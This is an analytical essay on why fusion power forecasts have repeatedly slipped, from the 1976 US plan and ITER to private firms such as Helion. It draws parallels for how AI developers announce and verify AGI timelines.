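Doubling the radius improves the product eightfold, and doubling the magnetic field improves it sixteenfold. The available magnets limited the field, so for decades the practical way to improve the product was to build larger machines. Princeton's largest tokamak in 1976 had a plasma radius of about half a metre, and the planners expected reactors to need two to four metres. Some private companies now hope to reach stronger fields with new superconductors.

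The machines' size made each test slow and expensive, and no theory was good enough to replace the tests. According to the same paper, no single model can accurately predict how much heat a plasma will lose to the walls. Small machines lose far more heat than they generate. Large ones should not, but researchers can only confirm this by building one. Some surprises have been good. In 1982 West German researchers accidentally discovered H-mode, a way of running a tokamak that markedly improves confinement.

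### Engineering left for later

Physicists first worked on getting more energy out of the plasma than they put in, and left much of what a power station needs for later. The largest problem is the fast neutrons that fusion produces. They weaken the metal around the plasma by knocking its atoms out of position, and they also make it radioactive. GAO reported in 1979 that, with the materials then available, the wall facing the plasma would last ten years or less. Properly testing better materials requires an intense source of fusion neutrons, most obviously a fusion reactor.

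The 1976 planners understood this and set aside $500 million for an engineering test reactor, but the United States never built it. Dean records that by 1997 a presidential advisory panel was complaining that the budget allowed no significant American work with other countries on materials that stay less radioactive. At one point the White House budget office proposed cutting all the remaining engineering from the programme. The shortage of money therefore delayed work on the technical problem.

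A fusion plant must also use its neutrons to breed tritium, which barely exists in nature and decays with a half-life of 12.3 years. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a plant delivering one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kg of tritium a year. Each fusion reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so each neutron must lead to an average of at least 1.05 new tritium nuclei to replace the fuel and cover decay and collection losses.

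A fusion plant can in principle breed its own tritium, because a fast neutron can knock further neutrons out of other atoms. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* gives an average of 1.2 new tritium nuclei per reaction. But the blanket that catches the neutrons has to surround the plasma almost completely while also carrying away the heat, and no fusion machine has yet bred its own fuel supply. Rafelski and Steinmetz call tritium breeding the central unsolved challenge, arguably harder than scaling up the existing experiments. They favour fuels that produce few neutrons, but every deuterium-tritium plant would need to breed tritium.

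Reliability has received the least attention. TFTR and JET were designed to sustain high power for only a few seconds, but a power station would have to run for months. Laser fusion has further to go. GAO noted that glass lasers could fire about once an hour, while a commercial plant would need about ten shots a second, which is 36,000 times the rate. The National Ignition Facility uses a glass laser, a type that most researchers already considered unsuitable for power stations in 1979.

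Some critics conclude that the remaining problems put fusion power out of reach. Dittmar expects that commercial fusion will never arrive and thinks existing knowledge is enough to settle the matter. Manheimer, a retired physicist from the US Naval Research Laboratory, thinks commercial fusion power is extremely unlikely this century (*Fusion breeding and pure fusion development*, 2022). Manheimer proposes using fusion neutrons to make fuel for ordinary fission reactors, which would relax the demands on the fusion machine at least tenfold, and estimates that this could be ready in about 35 years. The paper also denies, against overwhelming evidence, that there is a climate crisis, which is a reason to be cautious about its other confident claims.

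Paz-Soldan replies that the physics was never impossible, but still calls fusion "one of the great unsolved technical challenges of our time". In 1999, a task force advising the US energy secretary was similarly confident that researchers could achieve and control a large enough energy gain, and said the timing would depend on funding, management, creativity and international cooperation.

The delays so far cannot settle this dispute, because no programme has yet advanced far enough to be held up by tritium supply or the lifetime of the wall. These problems are a good reason to expect further delays, though they explain little of the past ones.

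### One machine at a time

Even the aggressive version of the 1976 plan was a chain. Its planners scheduled the start of each machine for the year in which the one before it was due to begin operating:

- ignition test reactor: start in 1979, operate in 1985
- experimental power reactor: start in 1985, operate in 1991
- demonstration plant: start in 1991, operate in 1998

The schedule had no slack, so a delay at any step pushed back everything after it. For example, the Energy Research and Development Administration worked out that putting off the choice of an ignition test reactor from 1979 to 1983 could move the demonstration plant from 1998 to 2004. The four-year wait could become a six-year delay because the programme made its major decisions only at fixed intervals. A fusion programme may get one large test in a generation, whereas an AI developer can train and test several systems in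 a year.

ITER shows how the dates slipped in practice. In 1979 the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan were already discussing the next large tokamak together. Design work on ITER grew out of the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. During the 1990s, Dean writes, the partners could not move from design to construction, mostly for financial reasons, and in 1998 the United States withdrew on orders from Congress. The others continued with a smaller, cheaper design. In 2004 they were still choosing between sites in France and Japan.

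The partners, including the United States again, signed the construction agreement in 2006. The project has since revised its schedule three times.

| Schedule set in | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

ITER's first operation was ten years away in 2006 and still ten years away in 2024, so the date slipped by one year for every year that passed. The date for deuterium-tritium operation slipped by 12 years over 14 years, or 0.86 years per year. Part of the slip in first operation is due to a harder target. The project now plans to start in 2034 with a somewhat more complete machine instead of a brief first test. The deuterium-tritium date, however, has referred to much the same event throughout.

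Construction costs also rose, from the roughly €5 billion the partners expected in 2006 to more than €20 billion in later estimates. Managers blamed the latest delay on the COVID-19 pandemic and defects in components that nobody had made before. Sections of the steel vessel that surrounds the plasma did not match closely enough to weld together as planned, and cooling pipes on the heat shields had corroded and cracked. For political reasons, different countries manufacture different parts of the machine, which makes such faults harder to prevent and slower to fix.

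### How much each cause explains

ITER's schedule shows roughly how much of the delay came from starting late and how much from slow construction. The 1976 planners wanted to start work on their ignition test reactor in 1979 and run it in 1985. The partners agreed to build ITER in 2006 and expect to run it in 2034, 49 years later than the 1976 plan. The late start accounts for 27 of those years, and the other 22 come from construction taking 28 years instead of six.

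Money and politics account for most of the 27 years, but designers also needed results from TFTR and JET, which did not run at full power with deuterium and tritium until the 1990s. Dean thinks magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if Congress had paid for a smaller American ignition machine in the early 1990s. The 22 years were due mainly to physics and engineering. The machine had to be huge because of heat loss, and its parts were hard to make and fit together. An unwieldy partnership added to the delay. A shortage of money therefore explains perhaps half of the slip since 1976.

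The planners allowed 13 years between the ignition test reactor and the demonstration plant, so the test reactor's delay pushed the plant back by the same amount. Even if nothing else goes wrong, adding 13 years to ITER's 2034 start gives 2047, close to the 2050s date in the European roadmap.

The funding defence hardly applies before 1976. According to GAO, forecasters in the 1950s expected a demonstration plant within ten years. By 1976 the aggressive date was 1998. The date slipped by about thirty years almost entirely because researchers misunderstood how plasmas behave.

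Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, argues that outside events, often global ones, caused every major rise and fall in support for fusion, and that scientific results alone were never enough to cause one. If so, researchers could not have predicted their budgets, and the cuts after 1980 should not count against their technical judgement. The delays in the 1950s, those at the National Ignition Facility and most of those at ITER since 2006 should count against it, because the researchers had the money and were still wrong about the date.

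## How public fusion research kept its funding and credibility

Governments have paid for fusion research through more than seventy years of missed dates. They have cut budgets, cancelled machines and let staff go, but the large national programmes have survived. Supporters gave many reasons for carrying on, which can be sorted by whether they relied on a test the programme could have failed. A measurement can come out badly and an outside review can recommend closure, so a programme that does well in either has earned some trust. National prestige, by contrast, is an argument for spending whether or not the research is working.

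### ZETA and the Soviet tokamak

British physicists made fusion's most public mistake. On 30 August 1957 ZETA, a doughnut-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory and then the world's largest fusion experiment, began to produce large numbers of neutrons. This looked like fusion, because deuterium nuclei release neutrons when they fuse and the plasma seemed to be at five million degrees. On 24 January 1958 about 400 members of the press came to Harwell to hear about the result. According to ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018), Cockcroft began by cautioning that nobody had proved where the neutrons came from, but when pressed he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from fusion. The next day's newspapers promised unlimited fuel for millions of years.

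Harwell physicists then checked the direction of ZETA's neutrons, which a hot, fusing plasma should send out equally in all directions. The neutrons favoured one direction, and that direction reversed when the physicists reversed the electric current in the plasma. Instabilities had produced the neutrons by accelerating some nuclei into slower ones. Harwell withdrew the claim in May 1958, and Time reported that controlled fusion might be further away than people had hoped. Rendel Pease later ran British fusion research. In his foreword to the official history, Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960* (1993), he wrote that excitement "overrode the judgement of the commanders" and left a lasting impression on politicians.

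The Atomic Energy Authority kept funding British fusion after the retraction, although it cancelled two planned machines in the next two years. In February 1959 it dropped a much larger successor to ZETA that was meant to produce net power. In August 1960 it cancelled that machine's replacement, which was already partly assembled, because the design assumed that plasma has no electrical resistance. The authority also gave fusion its own laboratory, at Culham near Oxford, and by 1967 the work was costing £4 million a year.

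The large cut came nine years after the retraction, and for a different reason. In July 1967 the technology minister, Anthony Wedgwood Benn, told Parliament that spending would fall by nearly half over five years. According to Hansard (1967), the official record of debates, he said that cheap fusion power had proved much harder than expected and no reactor was in sight, while fission looked promising, especially the fast breeder reactor. Benn was right about fusion, but Britain's fast breeders never reached commercial use either. Hansard also records that the Earl of Bessborough objected in the House of Lords that France and the Soviet Union were setting up new fusion laboratories, but this did not prevent the cut.

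Culham had 260 professional staff working on fusion when Benn spoke, and the government planned to have 132 by 1972. Airey Neave, who represented most of them in Parliament, complained in a debate recorded in Hansard (1968) that the government would not publish the review behind the decision, and that the reviewers had spent one day at the laboratory. The junior minister who replied said that a "powerful body of opinion" had wanted to close the work down. Pease, by then Culham's director, told Physics Today he hoped to survive by narrowing the fusion research and taking on other work. The activities the government chose to reduce included work on diagnostic techniques, the methods for measuring a plasma's behavior.

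The field soon needed those techniques. When Soviet physicists announced in 1968 that their T-3 tokamak had reached 10 million degrees, laboratories outside the Soviet bloc reacted with considerable scepticism, according to ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*. They had good reason, because ZETA's temperature readings had been wrong. The Soviet laboratory invited a team from Culham to Moscow to measure the temperature independently. The team shone a laser into the plasma and collected the light that bounced off the electrons. Faster electrons spread the light over a wider range of colours, so the width of the range gives the temperature.

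*Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) reported electron temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or about 1 to 12 million degrees. The results agreed with those from other methods wherever a direct comparison was possible. No earlier fusion machine had come close to such temperatures, according to UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow* (2019), and the result opened the way to JET and ITER.

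In 1967 Benn promised to look at the British programme again within five years, and the review took place on time. A panel under the physicist Harrie Massey found rapid scientific progress since the 1966 review and general confidence that fusion would work in the long run. Hansard (1973) records that the government agreed to three years of higher spending and expected the European Commission to pay part of Culham's costs. In the same period British AI research lost much of its public funding after a critical review.

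Massey was not a complete outsider. Hendry and Lawson note that Harwell had enlisted him in the early 1950s to help its fusion group with atomic physics. Even so, this is the most respectable recovery in fusion's history. The government cut the programme, set a date to reconsider, and restored some of the money after a sceptical rival team from Culham had confirmed the key result, that a tokamak could hold a hot plasma. But that result gave no one grounds for naming a year when fusion power would arrive, and Massey's panel called it a long-term objective.

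### The oil crisis and the 1980 Act

The British funding increase came in March 1973, seven months before the oil crisis. Elsewhere, much of the new money came because of the crisis. According to CCFE, the fusion centre at Culham, governments responded by stepping up research into alternative energy sources, including fusion. High oil prices gave them a good reason to want fusion power but were not evidence that it was close.

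In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, the US Congress tied fusion's timetable to its funding. It predicted a worldwide shortage of conventional fuels within a few decades and declared that progress in fusion was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". The Act set goals of a large engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Congress said that meeting these goals would require the annual budget to grow by 25% in each of the fiscal years 1982 and 1983 and to double within seven years.

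The Department of Energy, which would have to do the work, had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). In his signing statement, President Carter called the final version "a reasonable approach" and praised American leadership in the technology.

The Act itself provided no money. Its last section left the 1981 budget to the ordinary annual process and authorised nothing for later years. Congress could therefore set a date for a power plant without voting to pay for one. The gap between the goal and the budget opened almost immediately, as GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) shows:

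| Fiscal year | Budget the Act envisaged, $ million | Budget, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 394 (base year) | 394 |
| 1982 | 493 | 451 |
| 1983 | 616 | 466 |

The 1983 budget was 24% below the Act's level but still 18% above the 1981 budget in cash terms, at a time of cutbacks across the government. The Act may have helped to protect fusion funding for a while, even as the Act's goals lapsed. But by 1990 the budget had fallen to $318 million, about two-fifths of the $788 million planned for 1988 under the Act.

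The Department of Energy abandoned both the engineering machine and the demonstration plant. It planned instead to choose a design after 1988 for a single reactor of intermediate size, then let industry judge whether fusion could become a business. This was a reasonable response to a smaller budget. But the Act required a full management plan by January 1982, and the relevant committees still had not received it 15 months later. Officials blamed budget uncertainty and long government reviews. GAO thought the plan was especially important because the strategy had changed. Without it, Congress had no proper account of what had happened to the goal it had written into law.

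### Lidsky's criticism from the inside

The most damaging criticism of fusion in the 1980s came from Lawrence Lidsky, associate director of the Plasma Fusion Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founding editor of the *Journal of Fusion Energy*. In 1983 he published "The Trouble With Fusion" in MIT's magazine, *Technology Review*. Lidsky was one of the first engineers to point out how hard the engineering would be, and to ask whether a fusion plant would be desirable even if it worked, which a larger budget could not fully answer.

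Lidsky said he went public because he could not start a discussion inside the field: "Some didn't care and some didn't want to know." He resigned from his post at the centre soon afterwards, and Congress cut the fusion budget by 5% the following year, according to MIT News' *Retired MIT Professor Lidsky dies; questioned fusion power research*. The article may have contributed to the cut, but the budget was already well below the Act's targets. Lidsky later promoted a new type of fission reactor. After his death Jeffrey Freidberg, who then headed MIT's nuclear engineering department, said colleagues had not always welcomed Lidsky's messages at first, but that the messages had "stood the test of time".

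The National Academies similarly warned that the complexity of the problems in fusion might isolate researchers, and that this isolation might lead to wrong decisions.

The field eventually responded to its critics. In 1994 the Electric Power Research Institute, the research arm of the American utility industry, asked a panel of utility technologists what they would require of a practical fusion plant. *Fusion Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats their answer as the right place to start, since utilities would be the likely buyers. Stacey's *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999) replied one by one to Lidsky's article, published 16 years earlier, and several later attacks.

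Panels of physicists had often reviewed fusion, but they tended to judge whether the science was good. Lidsky's question was for customers to answer, so a programme could pass every scientific review without anyone answering it.

### From an energy programme to a science programme

When Congress cut the fusion programme's 1996 budget and its advisers removed the target date for a demonstration plant, the programme also changed how it described its work, but this did not restore its funding. It had once been almost completely devoted to practical fusion power. Afterwards it claimed to spend roughly two-thirds of its resources on the physics of hot plasmas and one-third on fusion power, according to *Fusion Research with a Future* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article argued for a significant shift back towards power.

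Supporters emphasised other benefits. A defence of the programme in Physics Today (1997) listed theories of turbulence, new ways to measure magnetic fields inside a plasma and better methods of making superconducting magnets. It also said that fusion was among the most reviewed federal science programmes and that successive outside panels had praised it. In Europe, advocates could no longer justify fusion as a model of cooperation between East and West after the Berlin Wall fell. Nuclear Engineering International's *In search of a master stroke* describes them looking for new justifications, with fusion electricity apparently as distant as ever.

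Governments had changed how they described fusion research before. In the 1968 debate on Culham, the junior minister said that the United States had already "rephased its objectives to emphasise the scientific nature" of its programme. Benn had said of the British work, "This is pure research; this is plasma physics." In 1980 Congress wrote fusion into law as an energy source, and by 1997 the American programme was mostly science again. These descriptions seem to have followed demand for new energy sources at least as closely as they followed results.

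The change in the 1990s was partly a matter of honesty, because the department had stopped promising a plant it could not afford to build and could deliver plasma physics on its existing budget. But without an arrival date, outsiders could no longer measure how fast the date was slipping, which had been the simplest way to check progress towards a power station. The by-products were real and justified some spending on plasma physics, but they gave almost no indication of when fusion would produce electricity.

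### Commitments between governments

Projects shared between countries are harder to cut than national ones. In 1988 the British government cut its fusion budget by 25%, saving £5 million over three years, but left its funding for the European machine JET untouched. The cut therefore fell on British experiments with other types of machine. A senior source at Culham called this "silly" because the other types might have better long-term prospects (Windridge, 2018, *Nuclear fusion*).

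JET lasted much longer than planned. European governments set it up in 1978 for 12 years and then extended its mandate three times, according to European Sources Online's *Gloomy future for EU nuclear fusion project*. Britain, as the host country, had a strong financial reason to keep it open. Steven Cowley, then head of fusion research at Culham, told a UK parliamentary committee that the centre received £27 million in a year from a British research council, which brought in £58 million of direct support from Europe. Closing the British part of the programme would have put more than £2 of European money at risk for each £1 saved.

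The United States was able to leave ITER in 1998 because the partners had not yet agreed to build anything, so it gave up only a share in a design. In January 2003, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin and said the project would help make commercial fusion energy available by mid-century.

The 2006 ITER agreement made leaving the project much harder. No member may withdraw during the first ten years. After that, any member except Europe, the host, may leave, but it still owes its contribution to construction costs. Members also make many of the parts, which sends much of the money to their own companies and laboratories. ITER has kept its members through repeated delays and a large rise in costs.

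An arrangement like this makes sense because a machine that takes decades to build cannot survive if each new parliament can cancel it. The American programme of the 1980s shows how annual budgets can disrupt a long plan. But the agreement would have held the partners together just as firmly if the design had been a mistake, so their continued membership is weak evidence that ITER will work, and weaker evidence that it will work on time.

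Other projects also suffered from the concentration on ITER. European researchers abandoned plans for a machine called the Next European Torus, and Italy's compact, high-field IGNITOR was delayed indefinitely. Windridge thinks that funders chose large, expensive machines because the scientific risk seemed lower, then did not provide enough money to build them quickly. Windridge has an interest in this view as a consultant to Tokamak Energy, which is developing compact machines. But the concentration on ITER is clear, and it left magnetic fusion heavily dependent on one late project.

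### Weapons research at the National Ignition Facility

In 1983 GAO noted that the Department of Energy was investigating laser fusion primarily for its military applications, which did not depend on generating electricity. Its value as an energy source was already in dispute, as Nuckolls (1982) admitted in *The feasibility of inertial-confinement fusion*, although a committee of experts had given the programme a positive review three years earlier.

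The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. Its weapons laboratories then needed other ways to study matter at the temperatures and pressures found inside a bomb, and the National Ignition Facility (NIF) was built to provide one. NIF began operating in 2009, and its managers planned to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012 but missed that deadline. Six years later, as Windridge reports, its best energy output was still less than a thirtieth of what ignition required.

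NIF passed a scientific gain of 1 in December 2022, about ten years late. It stayed open during the delay because even shots that failed to ignite gave the weapons laboratories useful data. A review that judged NIF only as an energy project could easily have closed it before it succeeded.

Congress knew it was buying weapons research, so the military funding was not a deception. But citing the steady budget of the National Ignition Facility (NIF) as a sign of confidence in fusion power would be misleading, because the weapons programme would have had the same reasons to pay for it even if no laser could ever run a power station.

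### The 2026 roadmap

American fusion is an energy programme again. In June 2026 the Department of Energy published a roadmap based on input from more than 800 scientists and engineers. It sets out the infrastructure needed to commercialise fusion within the next decade and gives detailed timelines for the department's milestones. A new Office of Fusion will carry out the roadmap. Dario Gil, the department's undersecretary for science, said the country now had the "sustained commitment" it needed. But Marshall (2026) reports in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* that the administration's budget for fiscal year 2027 proposed cutting fusion funding by roughly $40 million.

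In 1980, Congress set a target date 20 years away and did not provide the money. The situation in 2026 is uncomfortably similar, since the roadmap's horizon is about half as long and the administration has asked for less money than before. The roadmap could still do better than the 1980 Act, because Congress may refuse the cut and private companies now pay for work that only governments would once have funded. Its timelines also improve on the late-1990s programme, because outsiders can check whether the department meets them. The roadmap shows what the government wants, but it isn't evidence of how close fusion is until the department has met a few of those timelines.

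The British government has linked fusion to AI, a newer priority. In March 2026 it announced a £45 million supercomputer called Sunrise, meant to speed up fusion research and support an AI development zone linked to Culham, according to Culham Campus' *60 years of fusion at Culham*. The computer may well help fusion researchers, and supporting the AI zone gives the government a reason for the spending even if fusion is late.

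### What AI developers could borrow

AI developers could use outside verification, the best of fusion's methods, more easily than fusion laboratories can. Checking the T-3 result required an expedition to Moscow with a laser, whereas an outside group can test an AI model as soon as the developer gives it access. The Soviet laboratory set a demanding standard by letting a sceptical competitor bring its own instrument and publish what it found. A developer that chooses the tests, the testers and the results to release does not meet that standard. Even a proper check would support only the claim that the testers examined, just as the Moscow measurement confirmed a temperature but did not show when a fusion power station would be built.

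Cockcroft's prepared statement about ZETA was accurate. The trouble came from an estimate he gave under pressure, before his colleagues had run a test they could have run earlier. An AI company that announces AGI, or a date for it, before outside testing takes the same risk. It may have stronger reasons to do so, because the announcement can help it raise money.

Changing the goal would be easier in AI than it was in fusion, because anyone can tell whether a plant is selling electricity but AGI has no agreed definition. A company that missed its date could say that its aim had always been useful products or scientific discovery, much as the American fusion programme turned to plasma physics. It could also adopt an easier definition of AGI and declare success. The first change might be a sensible business decision, but either would hide the missed forecast unless the company also published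 the old target and said what had happened to it.

Governments can also support AI for military reasons or out of rivalry with other countries. A government that fears falling behind will keep spending whether AGI is three or thirty years away, so its spending is a poor guide to the date. Revenue from useful products is also a poor guide, because it can sustain an AI company without bringing AGI any closer.

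AI developers mostly lack the protection ITER has, because no treaty obliges a group of governments to keep paying for a particular AI model. The leading developers rely heavily on private investors, who can decline to fund the next round. Lidsky's experience may apply more directly to AI. He was senior and had a permanent academic post, but still could not get his colleagues to discuss whether their product would be worth having. An AI researcher whose income and shares depend on the company's valuation has more to lose by raising that question about AI.

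## What private fusion companies promised and delivered

The earliest target dates for fusion power now come from private companies, which chose the dates themselves and used them to raise money. Several got most of the money they sought, so they can't blame parliaments for missed dates as easily as the public programmes could.

The Fusion Industry Association, an American trade body, surveys private fusion companies every summer. The 56 companies in the latest survey raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July, bringing the total to $14.24 billion, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). The Fusion Industry Association dates the total from its first survey in 2021, but companies had raised about $1.9 billion of it before then.

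Governments probably provided more funding for fusion than private investors did in the few years before 2026. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) puts combined public and private funding in China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US at about €20.35 billion for 2022 to 2025, while companies in the association's surveys raised roughly $8 billion over much the same period. Andrew Holland, who runs the association, said that private investment had come to dominate fusion, which may be true of 2026.

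### Why the money came

Holland (2024), in *The Global Fusion Industry*, credited new materials, faster computers, better manufacturing and the results at the National Ignition Facility. He also credited venture capital, which had brought urgency and a greater tolerance for risk.

The most important of the new materials are high-temperature superconductors, which make stronger magnets possible. Doubling a tokamak's magnetic field lets designers shrink its radius by a factor of 2.5, and its volume by a factor of 16, for the same performance. Private investors can afford a machine of that size, but not another ITER. But a smaller machine producing the same power has less wall to absorb the neutrons, so the wall wears out sooner.

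The National Ignition Facility's result explains less of the investment. The first surge of money, $2.9 billion in a year, came before the July 2022 survey, and the facility didn't pass a scientific gain of 1 until December 2022. Annual funding then fell to $1.4 billion and later to $0.9 billion. The result may have helped laser companies later. KeyFacts Energy reports that Inertia, which builds on the Livermore research, raised $450 million in February 2026.

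Demand from data centres fits the second surge better. Microsoft agreed to buy fusion electricity from Helion in 2023, and Google made a similar agreement with Commonwealth Fusion Systems in June 2025. Annual funding recovered to $2.6 billion in the 2025 survey and reached $4.48 billion in the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, became Helion's chairman and a major backer in 2015. He left its board in 2026 while OpenAI and Helion explored a partnership. KeyFacts Energy mentions reported talks for Helion to supply OpenAI with 5 gigawatts by 2030, a hundred times the output of Helion's first planned plant.

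Some private investment in fusion therefore depends on expectations about AI. If investors lost faith in the AI boom, fusion companies could lose funding for reasons unrelated to plasma physics.

### What the companies told the surveys

The association asks companies when the first fusion plant anywhere will deliver electricity to a grid. For 2023 to 2025, the percentages are shares of the companies that answered, and the last column includes answers up to 2040.

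| Survey | Companies | Raised in the past year, $ billion | Answers to the grid question | First plant by 2035 | First plant by the end of the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | | | | 71% |
| 2022 | 33 | 2.9 | | | 93% |
| 2023 | 43 | 1.4 | 40 | 65% | 88% |
| 2024 | 45 | 0.9 | 37 | 70% | 89% |
| 2025 | 53 | 2.6 | 45 | 53% | 84% |
| 2026 | 56 | 4.5 | | | 71% |

The 2021 figure may not be comparable with the others. UKAEA's *New survey of fusion energy companies throws spotlight on important growing industry* (2021) reported that 71% of companies believed a 2030s target was "achievable", which a company could say without expecting it to be met. Envirotec's *Fusion funding more than doubles in 12 months says report* (2022) gives 83% for the same year. That is hard to reconcile with the 20% of companies that named the 2040s or 2050s, which leaves at most 80% for earlier dates. The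 93% for 2022 is better supported, since Holland's *Summary of Private Fusion Enterprise* (2022) also gives it.

Confidence probably fell by 13 percentage points between 2025 and 2026, from 84% to 71%, though a change in wording could account for some of the drop. The 2026 announcement refers to the first plant delivering "commercial electricity", and in earlier years the association asked separately when a plant would be commercially viable. In 2025, 29 of 44 companies (66%) answered that question with a date up to 2040, so 71% would be a small rise by that measure. But World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) describes the 71% as companies expecting power to reach the grid, so 84% is probably the right comparison.

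The comparison also depends on how many companies answered the question. In 2025, 38 companies expected a plant by the end of the 2030s, which was 84% of those who answered but only 72% of all the companies in the survey. If the association calculated its 2026 figure from all 56 companies, the share barely changed between the two years. But the association doesn't seem to calculate percentages this way in general, because it also reports that 67% of respondents named funding as a challenge, and no whole number of companies out of 56 rounds to 67%.

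A real fall is therefore more likely than not, though it amounts to only five to seven companies. Some of those may be new to the survey rather than companies that changed their minds, since six joined and three withdrew.

In its summary, the association said the timeline hadn't changed. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) said that confidence had grown, comparing 71% in 2026 with "over two-thirds" in 2021. But the 2021 figure was also 71%, and the comparison leaves out the four higher figures in between.

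The earlier surveys contain better evidence of a slip. In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2024* (2024), Holland wrote, "We have not seen timelines slip," which was fair at the time. A year later, the share of respondents expecting a plant by 2035 had fallen from 70% to 53%. If the answers are spread evenly within each five-year band, the median date moved from about mid-2034 in the 2023 survey to mid-2035 in the 2025 survey, a slip rate of roughly 0.6. The share expecting a commercially viable plant by the end of the 2030s also fell, from 84% in 2022 to 66% in 2025.

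In 2024 Holland blamed fusion's past delays partly on the difficulty of the work but mainly on expected funding that never arrived, and warned that companies would miss their targets if they raised only $1 billion a year. Funding rose to $2.6 billion the next year, but the companies' target dates still slipped.

The companies could reply that they need far more money. In 2025 their estimates of how much more they needed to reach commercial operation totaled $77 billion, eight times what they had raised so far, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025). As in the 1970s, new money also took time to have an effect. But the companies knew about both the funding they needed and this delay when they gave their earlier dates.

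The Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025) also gives reason to doubt that companies believe their own schedules. Of the 41 companies that gave a date for supplying a grid themselves, 31 said by 2035, but only 24 of the 45 that answered a question about the first fusion plant anywhere expected it to supply a grid by then. The association attributes differences between its charts to different companies answering each question. That could explain the gap only if at least seven of the eight companies that skipped the question about the first plant were among the 31. More likely, some companies gave an earlier date for their own plant than for the first plant anywhere.

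### Helion's dates

Helion has had the industry's most ambitious schedule and has publicly revised it. Its design comes from work that the physicist John Slough continued through small space-propulsion contracts after federal support for alternative types of fusion had largely ended. The machine fires two rings of plasma at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres per hour, and a magnetic field squeezes them as they merge. The hot plasma then expands and pushes back against the field, which drives an electric current through the surrounding coils. If this works, the plant will not need a steam turbine.

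When Helion raised $500 million in 2021, it said its seventh prototype, Polaris, could demonstrate net electricity (a plant gain above 1) as soon as 2024. Polaris only began operating at the end of that year.

Helion signed its contract with Microsoft in 2023, before Polaris was running. According to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, Helion committed to opening a plant in Malaga, Washington, by 2028 and supplying 50 megawatts by 2029, with financial penalties if it failed. Helion began site work for the plant, called Orion, in July 2025.

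The first major results from Polaris came in February 2026. Helion (2026) announced that the machine had fused deuterium and tritium, a first for a private company, and reached 150 million degrees Celsius. Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist at the University of Michigan, reviewed some of the data and said he had seen evidence of both. His review is stronger evidence than an unsupported claim, but weaker than the Culham team's independent test of the Soviet tokamak. Helion did not claim net electricity, which was by then more than a year overdue. Its chief executive, David Kirtley, nevertheless told Blum that the company was still on schedule to send its "first electrons to the grid in 2028" (*Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*, 2026).

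Investors were satisfied enough to put $465 million into Helion in June, in a round that increased its valuation to $15.5 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*).

On 8 September the news site Axios published Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, which compared old and new versions of Helion's website. Helion had made two changes:

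- **Orion:** Helion had removed a prediction that the plant would begin producing electricity by 2028. The new text said it would "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase.
- **Polaris:** The goal had changed from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion".

The change to Polaris's goal matters more, because a machine could meet the new goal by turning a little fusion energy into electricity while consuming far more electricity than it made. Helion explained on its website that the industry had never defined net electricity well and that the term caused confusion. Fusion companies do use several measures of gain, but Helion could have published a definition and kept the target.

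Helion's public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, had already said at a conference that Orion would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the Microsoft contract required the plant to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of that year. It is unclear whether the plant must also be supplying electricity by then, and both companies declined to comment.

A week after the Axios article, Helion added $35 million to its June round, bringing it to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). On 23 November, Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) reported that the new schedule was full power by the end of 2030. By then, Kirtley was asking Congress to extend a manufacturing tax credit that begins to phase out in 2030.

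Helion's slip rate doesn't look especially bad. The original deal allowed a year to build up to full power, so the full-power date has moved from 2029 to 2030 in about three and a half years, a rate of roughly 0.3. The date for net electricity is harder to score because Helion has dropped the target without replacing it. The slip rate also doesn't reflect the weaker wording for 2028, since a plant that has begun "initial operations" might not have sold any electricity.

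### The physicists' objections

Helion's design depends on wasting very little energy. A magnetic plant with ordinary turbines needs a scientific gain of about 2.6 just to power itself. Helion says its coils can recover electricity at more than 95% efficiency. If 95% of all the energy were recovered as usable electricity, the fusion reactions would need to release only about 5% as much energy as the machine put in.

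The amount of fusion energy required rises sharply with losses. Helion's models suggest it can turn more than 85% of the plasma's energy into useful electricity. At exactly 85%, fusion would need to release energy equal to about 18% of the energy put in, more than three times the earlier figure. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that direct recovery would be a real advantage if Helion could achieve it.

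Several physicists think the losses will be much larger than Helion expects. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, argued in a 2026 paper that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to make up for them. He told Axios that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", but he also said he was pessimistic about every fusion company's chances of producing electricity.

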